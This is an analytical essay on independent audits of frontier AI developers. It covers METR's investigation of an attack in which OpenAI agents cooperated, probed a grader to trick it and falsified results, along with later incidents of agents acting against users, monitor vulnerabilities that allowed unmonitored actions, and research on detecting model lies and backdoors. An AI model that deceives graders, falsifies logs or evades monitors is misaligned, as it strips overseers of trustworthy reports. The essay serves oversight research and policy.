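The reports are hard to reconcile on two points, one of which is the agents' motive. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the main reason for the attack was to learn how the grader worked so that the agents could trick it. The difference matters because an agent that studies how to deceive whoever checks its work could make those checks unreliable, which is more serious than the familiar problem of stealing answers.

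METR's data support its view, but less clearly than its statement suggests. Of the 100 agents it examined that joined at the peak of the attack, 97 showed interest in the grader, but 89 also wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check the results closely. OpenAI's shorter post is closer to METR's explanation than OpenAI's technical report is, because the post describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag.

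The other disagreement is about falsified records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found falsified results in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant a different set of logs, but neither report explains this. METR couldn't raise the point because it hadn't seen OpenAI's text, but OpenAI had received a draft with METR's finding a week before publication.

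### Was it independent?

METR called its investigation "independent" in the title, and some readers objected online. OpenAI had set the dates, supplied the evidence and computing, and kept the right to remove non-public information. It could also decline to invite METR next time. One critic argued that no other industry would call this independent, and that OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an outside review without submitting to a real one. This critic thought the investigators had done well with what they had and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, especially since it excluded the takeover of OpenAI's own systems.

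The harshest objection was that the investigators should have refused to continue. Agents were already cooperating before the period the transcripts covered, so the critic thought it made little sense to study their conduct without records of how the cooperation began. The investigators had seen only one transcript from before July 6, which showed an agent discovering a message board that others were already using. One investigator replied that the causes of the behavior were outside the investigation's scope, as the report stated.

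In a footnote to the report, the investigators explain that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They acknowledge that these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their claims and conclusions on the seven questions, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and providing more data when asked.

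This is unusually candid, but readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter. The critics are right that "independent" is too strong for the investigation as a whole. The investigators reached their own conclusions, some of which were awkward for OpenAI, but the company controlled which events they could examine and had a say in how they described those events.

The report was more than public relations, though. OpenAI was under pressure to disclose more. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had written to ask for details and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena. But the incident had not triggered a mandatory report, so the investigators had no legal right to the evidence. Their main leverage was that OpenAI had already announced their involvement and would be embarrassed if they publicly withdrew. They made a milder threat by writing in their draft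 that most of the evidence was missing, and they received it within about a week. If they had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, in which the company gave no count of the attackers and assured readers that the tampering had not affected the logs.

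## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditors?

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, so money can't explain the compromises its investigators made in the Hugging Face report. OpenAI's influence came from controlling the invitation, the evidence and the redactions.

A developer may have the power to choose an auditor, pay it, grant or end its access, and approve its text. Each of these powers can change what the public learns, even if everything the auditor writes is true.

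### How a true report can still mislead

The invented developer from the opening section had a coding agent that rewrote a test in 140 of 10,000 runs. Suppose its managers would prefer that the public hear little about this.

AI developers could choose an auditor whose expertise doesn't cover the model's problems. For example, a firm that specialises in biological weapons would question the model about pathogens and report the answers accurately, but it would have no reason to search for edited test files.

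If the managers also pay the auditor, it may hope for another contract. It could open its report with better news, leave the 140 runs until page 30 and call them "occasional test edits". OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. That rules out paying for a favourable finding, but an auditor may still want to be hired again. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn about less visible ties, such as auditors who own shares in a developer or later take a job there.

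The managers could instead limit the auditor's access, by handing over transcripts from the finished model only or by ending the visit after two days. The auditor would then truthfully report that it found no edited tests in the material it reviewed. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

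This dependence is weakest with open-weight models, which an auditor can download without asking the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels the organisation's evaluations by whether the developer took part. The evaluations of GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were partnerships. The evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, had no company involvement.

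If the managers can edit the report, they could strike out "140 of 10,000" as confidential and leave "a small number of runs". They could also fix the agent during the review period, so that the report describes a problem they have already solved. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessment give developers time to fix the problems assessors find before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's staff ignored a warning.

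### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor and paid it directly, and the auditor's report went to the state pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with 473 of these plants. About half of them, drawn by lot, moved to a new system:

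- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution varies between plants), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

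Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one, where someone else chose them, paid them and checked their work. So the trial didn't succeed just by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

This is strong evidence that the terms of an audit can matter more than the auditor's character. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't cleanly separate their effects. Copying only the central pool might have a much smaller effect.

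The numbers also may not apply to AI audits. An engineer can check a chimney reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney. Much of an AI audit consists of judgements, such as whether a company's evidence supports its claim of low risk, and two competent auditors may honestly disagree. The nearest equivalent to repeating the measurement would be to have a second team score a random sample of the same transcripts. That would catch a wrong count, but not a correct count placed where few readers will see it, such as on page 30 of the report.

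Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, enough auditors to share among them and a regulator with authority over both. Only a few organisations can examine the few frontier developers, and no developer has to accept a randomly assigned auditor. Because METR refuses payment, the fee is the part of the trial least relevant to it. The finding probably applies better to commercial audit firms, which need the income.

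Koivula and Tlaie propose a system for AI similar to Gujarat's. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the auditors and pay them. Auditors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Auditors need this funding because the donations that have kept several of them going are unpredictable and too small for the amount of work.

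The proposal would take two of the four powers, choosing and paying the auditor, away from the individual company, although Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to provide the initial funding and bring the founding members together. They also say that auditors need sufficient access, and suggest secure ways to provide it. But a company that disliked the fund's choice of auditor could still share very little unless it were required to share more.

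### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's contract excerpts of November 2025 require an auditor to get the company's approval before publishing anything. They also classify the auditor's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an auditor who signed would need permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to.

Another excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except those covering trade secrets. AI changes so quickly that a warning about a particular model would have little practical use by then. The excerpts allow court-ordered disclosures but include no exception for a danger the auditor thinks the public should know about.

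OpenAI's review for factual accuracy can prevent embarrassing mistakes, but it gives the company considerable power when it disagrees with the auditor about the facts. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and METR gave accounts of the falsified logs that were hard to reconcile. If OpenAI had had the right to approve METR's report for accuracy, it could have insisted on its own account.

METR explained how such a review worked when it published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, but METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and wouldn't interfere with its conclusions about risk. METR didn't change its conclusions or tone, and it remained free to publish anything based only on public information.

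OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The arrangement worked well in June because OpenAI chose not to use this power, but readers of later reports can't assume it will do the same when the findings are worse. In August, METR did revise the tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI.

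### What a redaction summary statement tells a reader

Auditors can partly make up for company redactions by stating whether anything removed was important to their conclusions. METR did this in the redaction summary statements it attached to its Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report.

The statement is useful because the auditor has seen the full text. A company may still remove crucial evidence, but the auditor can then tell readers that something important is missing. That gives the company a reason to redact less, since readers may think worse of a disclosed gap than they would have of the evidence.

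But the auditor judges a deletion's importance by its effect on the auditor's own conclusions. In the invented case, it could conclude that the risk is low, let the developer delete the figure of 140 runs, and truthfully state that no deletion affected the conclusion. A reader who wanted to know how often the agent cheated would lose the figure they needed. The statement also doesn't cover evidence that the auditor never received, or sentences it never wrote because it expected the developer to remove them. Outsiders can't check the statement without seeing the deleted text.

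Auditors also have to negotiate the right to make such a statement. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and this time the two organisations could not independently disclose what it had removed.

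The full report described ways around a security system that was still in use, so there were good reasons not to publish it at once. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Without the details or a statement about the redactions, a reader can't tell whether the summary left out exploit code or an unflattering conclusion. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future evaluations.

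### The pledges of September and the talks of October

In September 2026, the heads of both companies promised much more than these contracts provided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI also said assessors should have "editorial independence".

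OpenAI's principles for outside assessment, published on September 22, let assessors control their findings but also let developers protect sensitive information and request redactions. These provisions conflict whenever the evidence for a finding is itself sensitive.

Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month: independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The White House document that executives signed on September 29 called for independent reviews but did not explain how they should work. The next day, Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that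 the evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave the findings little weight in their decisions.

Reuters then reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been asking for significant control over what embedded auditors could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One of these people said Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have changed by October 8. The companies feared that auditors working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether to have employees watch the auditors at work and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

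The fear has some basis, because an auditor who spends months with a company's unreleased models and training methods will learn things that a competitor would pay for. But both measures would have drawbacks for the public. An employee may be less willing to raise a problem with an auditor if a colleague is in the room, and a ban on auditors working at two companies would make the companies harder to compare.

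Both companies disputed parts of this account:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to Reuters | "Significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions | It was not seeking approval over the full text of reports |
| Auditor's freedom | Evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish | Evaluators can disclose whether OpenAI made major redactions |
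| Power the company keeps | It can comment on and approve reports by firms that are new to it | It redacts confidential information |

Anthropic's distinction between new and older partners makes sense as a way to protect secrets, since the company has little basis for trusting a new firm. But readers have the most reason to want unedited reports from new auditors, which have no record of criticising the company. A new auditor also has a reason to be agreeable, because it must maintain a good relationship with the company to earn the freedom that older partners have.

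Anthropic plans to use Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In its September announcement, Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Accenture also sells AI services to other businesses, so its commercial interests extend beyond the audit fee. Nothing suggests that these interests have affected Faculty's work, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. It would help if Faculty stated on the first page of its report whether Anthropic approves the text.

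### Three dismissals

OpenAI also fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the firings were justified.

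The researchers later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to auditors. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer.

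Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have had a real complaint about how the researchers handled information and still have been backing away from the pledge. Whether or not the complaint was justified, the dismissals may affect future audits, because employees who might tell an auditor about an overlooked problem now know that three colleagues who worked with auditors lost their jobs over what they had shared.

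### Four agreements with OpenAI

On November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The terms differ considerably:

| Auditor | What it will examine | Main access | What the public should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone could detect it | Training data and code, reasoning from training runs, monitoring records, unreleased models and intermediate versions | Two reports, subject to redaction |
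| METR | Misaligned behavior in one very large training run, including failures that OpenAI missed | Intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests and many past transcripts | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
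| Goodfire | How training shapes a model, and how to debug it | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own tools | Some lessons and findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR has the most freedom of the auditors but the narrowest scope. It can set its own priorities and design its own searches, but only for OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on what it should cover.

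By the announced dates, Apollo's assessment is the longest of the three meant to check OpenAI's safety. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavorable. The same promise applies to redactions. The promise will be hard to enforce, because one paragraph can both reveal a trade secret and make the company look bad.

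Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets management decide whether criticism from its own staff can be used as evidence when Apollo has no other source.

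Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail how the four powers are divided. Transluce takes no money, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. During the six-week assessment, which starts in early December, Transluce may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

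Transluce has editorial control over its report, with one large exception besides redaction. It can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was one of these. If Transluce found similar conduct in another research prototype, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report, but it couldn't tell the public. The committee is independent of the company's managers, so it may well act on a serious warning, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

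Goodfire looks least like an auditor. Mowshowitz compares its work to contract work for OpenAI, and mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Helping a developer debug its models is legitimate and may make them safer, but readers shouldn't give the resulting publication the weight of an independent audit.

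### "Employee-like" access

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four auditors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She argued that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

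If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the list of approved contacts approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. Such an employee couldn't discuss a complaint about management with Apollo without management knowing, which removes much of the reason to approach an outsider.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each auditor and had the final say on much of what they would investigate. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments and thought the auditors were good choices, but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney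 general, who sued OpenAI that week, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly retreat from. He argued that embedded auditing can't work if auditors are "hired to do a specific job". An employee can notice something odd in another team's work and ask about it, but an auditor with an agreed claim to test and a list of approved contacts mostly finds things that someone anticipated.

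OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request a formal statement about something they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which she said matter most for assessing key safety claims.

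The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and Apollo called its pilot a first step. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its White House commitments. Those commitments were vague enough to make that plausible, but Altman had promised something more specific.

The agreements do have one important advantage over the contract excerpts from a year earlier, which treated the terms themselves as confidential. Apollo and Transluce have published many of their terms and can tell readers how OpenAI's limits affected their conclusions. Readers of their reports should be able to tell whether the auditors looked and found nothing or OpenAI did not let them look, which few earlier audit summaries made possible.

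It should become clearer in early 2027 whether this is a first step or the most that OpenAI will allow. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment then, lasting about eight weeks, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. They have not finalised the details.

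## How much access does an auditor need?

OpenAI's November agreements give each of its four auditors access to a different mix of models, records and contacts. The right mix depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Asking a model enough questions may be all it takes to check whether it treats two groups of people equally, but an auditor investigating why an agent attacked another company may need to see how the developer trained it and talk to the people who did.

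### The kinds of access

With black-box access, the simplest kind, the auditor sends the model prompts and reads its answers. Customers can do this too, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that it is a poor basis for an audit. A product's safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and request limits can leave a tester with too little data. The researchers would let auditors switch off the filters and use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Even then, nobody can try every possible prompt. If someone has planted a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that a particular input sets off, the auditor would have to guess the input to find it.

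A developer can provide the raw chain of thought with little extra work, because the model writes it anyway. Reading it helps an auditor tell a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or isn't trying.

Some auditors also want to look inside the model. A model processes its input in layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. The final layer gives a score to every possible next token, and software converts the scores into probabilities. With grey-box access, an auditor sees some of these numbers and may be able to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether hidden abilities emerge. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect and alter all of the model's internal workings.

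The evidence that access to a model's internals helps auditors is encouraging but mixed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data found the objective, while a team that could only send prompts did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, we can't tell which one mattered. In another study the paper cites, lie detectors that used a model's internals did only a little better than detectors without them.

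Training information includes the data, the tasks a model practises on, the rewards it receives and the checkpoints, which are versions of the model that staff save during training. An auditor who tests only the finished model may miss misconduct that appeared halfway through training and then stopped showing. Apollo Research expects this to happen with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes three tiers of access that Apollo proposed in July 2026. Auditors would first test the checkpoints, then examine the training data and records of practice runs, and finally review how the developer responded to warning signs.

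Reviewing how the developer responds matters to anyone who relies on chains of thought. If staff repeatedly respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking examples, they may teach it to write nicer reasoning without changing what it does. Each correction might look sensible on its own, so an auditor would need the whole history to notice the pattern.

Apollo has tried the first tier on checkpoints from an experimental training run of OpenAI's o3, after fine-tuning them on invented documents. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader over the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This suggests a model's inclinations can change a lot during training. But this tendency grew, so the result isn't an example of the disappearance Apollo fears.

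Logs of internal use record what agents do in the company's own work, outside designed tests. An auditor can't recover this information by questioning the model, which usually has no memory of earlier runs. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which drew partly on private information about internal use, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

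Staff can explain what the records leave out, such as why a team dismissed an alert, and can tell an auditor which records to ask for.

Auditors also need time to use their access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

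### Three simulated audits

Companies and auditors mostly argue about how far into the model an auditor may look. Goyal and colleagues investigated whether more data or more computing power could serve instead. In their experiments, a small neural network called a probe did the auditor's job. They trained it on examples with known answers, tested it on new ones and varied three resources:

- **Access:** the probe saw only the model's answer, then also the score or probabilities behind it, then also the hidden layers (those between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.
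- **Data:** the probe had more or fewer queries or transcripts to work with.
- **Computing power:** the probe itself was larger or smaller, measured by its number of parameters.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices, for three kinds of audit:

| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer pass off the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
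| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, as a bank might sort loan applications into "approve" and "reject". The fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

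gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

The gap can range from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured how far, on average, the probe's estimates were from the true value. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced this error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The main difficulty is collecting enough outputs for a reliable average.

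In the second audit, when the auditor asks about one case, the developer cheats by returning the model's answer to a similar case that had the opposite outcome. A lender with a biased model could do this to look fair. The researchers scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

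The probe scored about 0.50 when it had only the final answer, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" or "no" does not indicate which input produced it. Access to the score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retained traces of the question the model had actually received. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

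Those gains raise the average to only about 0.69. The best combinations did better, but an auditor with full access could still miss a lot of cheating if it were short on other resources.

For the third audit, the researchers used transcripts in which a language model labels a statement true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not those instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less.

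This audit also gives the clearest example of substituting one resource for another. The probe scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A developer that refused to reveal any hidden layer could therefore nearly make up for it by providing thirty times as many transcripts. The best score, 0.98, required both hidden-layer access and the additional transcripts. Extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers in Mistral's model, but this was not true of every model.

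The probes did much worse on new types of lie. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the type they were trained on but only 0.67 on new types. In one new type, a model gave a different answer under pressure than it did in neutral conditions, and the probes did no better than guessing at detecting this in two of the models. More training data often made the probes slightly worse at recognising new types, perhaps because they had learned features specific to lying on instruction.

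These results don't establish how much access an audit of a frontier model requires. The classifiers in the first two audits took five numbers as input and had fewer than 1,000 parameters each. The language models were more realistic, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, but the lies came from an existing test collection. The probes also learned from examples that researchers had already labelled as honest or dishonest, which an auditor looking for a new kind of deception won't have. The experiments covered access only to the models' outputs and layers, so the finding that deeper layers added little to lie detection is no argument against showing an auditor training records or incident logs.

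Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. They argue that a backdoor would be very hard to find through prompts alone, even for an auditor with the full training data. The manipulation audit supports this, since no amount of data helped a probe that saw only final answers. But they accept that a company in a hurry could partly make up for a short evaluation by revealing the model's probabilities, which give a steadier estimate from fewer samples. A company that offers an auditor more of one thing in place of another should therefore have to show that the substitute works for the question being audited.

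### What the main proposals ask for

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels by how confident an auditor can be. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while at the higher levels it takes less on trust and examines the whole company. They recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and a broader view of the company's risks. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

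Charnock and colleagues also use numbered levels, but theirs describe what the auditor receives. Access Level 1 includes prompting, basic information, the raw chain of thought and the helpful-only version of the model. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, probabilities and details of how the developer ran its own tests. Level 3 adds full access to the model's internals, complete test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide Level 2 today without significant security risks. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed frontier model.

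The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, approached the question as a security problem. Its taskforce consulted 39 experts, with support from Google, and published its results in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper matches each kind of access with the risks it creates and with precautions for the developer, the evaluator or both, but the taskforce deliberately left "sufficient access" undefined.

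On July 28, 2026, METR proposed that investigators of an incident run every model involved and try to reproduce the conduct in similar situations. They would also read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI to search the training data for similar behavior. For the deepest investigations, METR suggested removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see whether the behavior goes away. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who agreed on their scope with OpenAI on July 29, could not run the main model.

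METR later proposed regular assessments of the risk that developers could lose control of their AI. These would examine a developer's internal incidents, whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misconduct, whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

| Proposal | What it is for | Access to the model | Other access | Time |
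|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, January | Audits of whole companies | Internals, in proportion to the assurance level | Training, use of computing power, governance records, staff | Periodic reviews plus continuous monitoring |
| Charnock and colleagues, January | Tests for dangerous abilities | From prompting to full internals | Information on training data, tests and safeguards | At least 20 working days |
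| Hurel and colleagues, May | Making access secure | From prompting to full internals | Data, settings and computing infrastructure | Time-limited access, no set length |
| METR, July | Investigations of incidents | Every model involved | Full transcripts, staff, searches of training data | Weeks or months |

The lists from Charnock and colleagues and from RUSI include neither staff interviews nor logs of agents working inside the company. This is reasonable for a test of what a model could do, such as help someone make a weapon, but it would be a serious gap in an inquiry into what a model has already done. A company could provide the highest level of access that Charnock and colleagues describe and still leave an auditor unable to find out why its staff had ignored a warning.

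The labels can also mislead. RUSI borrowed Charnock and colleagues' three levels but moved the raw chain of thought from Level 1 to Level 2. A reader who learns only that an auditor had "Level 1 access" can't tell whether it saw the model's reasoning. Audit summaries should list what the auditor saw instead of relying on a number.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic came much closer to what METR had asked for. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details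 of the models' architecture (their internal design).

METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers for other evaluators, and organisations in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

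This looks like a real step towards Brundage and colleagues' level 2, and it removes much of the problem of asking only questions agreed in advance. The exception for architecture could still matter, because Anthropic can withhold details that may determine whether a model can reason in neuralese, the internal code that METR asked companies about for its Frontier Risk Report.

### A test that neither side could fully see

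An evaluator who tests a closed model normally has to reveal its private questions to the developer. The developer could avoid this by giving the evaluator the model's weights, but it would then risk losing its most valuable property.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage leads, tried a way around this with Google in the summer of 2026. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. As MINT Research describes, the test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was meant to work like this:

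1. AVERI took unused questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test run by the benchmarking group MLCommons.
2. Each side submitted the code it needed. It could hide passages that contained trade secrets, but hidden passages could use only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data over the network.
3. The two sides approved the code and agreed on who would receive the results.
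4. The hardware produced an attestation, a signed statement of what code it was running, so that neither side could substitute something else.
5. AVERI's questions and Google's weights entered the enclave in encrypted form.
6. Gemini answered the questions inside the enclave.
7. AVERI alone decrypted the answers and graded them, then gave Google a confidential report.

The second step lets an evaluator approve code it can't read, because the hidden passages can't leak the questions. But the engineers didn't have time to rebuild all of Google's code to fit this design, so some of it was neither inspected nor on the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the system software. AVERI still had to trust Google on these points, which would be a serious weakness if an auditor suspected a developer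 of cheating.

A mature version of this method could prevent the answer-swapping in Goyal and colleagues' second audit, since the developer couldn't secretly run different code. The auditor would still need proof that the weights belonged to the model customers use. AVERI's access was also shallow, because it saw only Gemini's answers. In principle, both sides could approve code that examines the activations too. Charnock and colleagues hope tools like this will make white-box audits safer.

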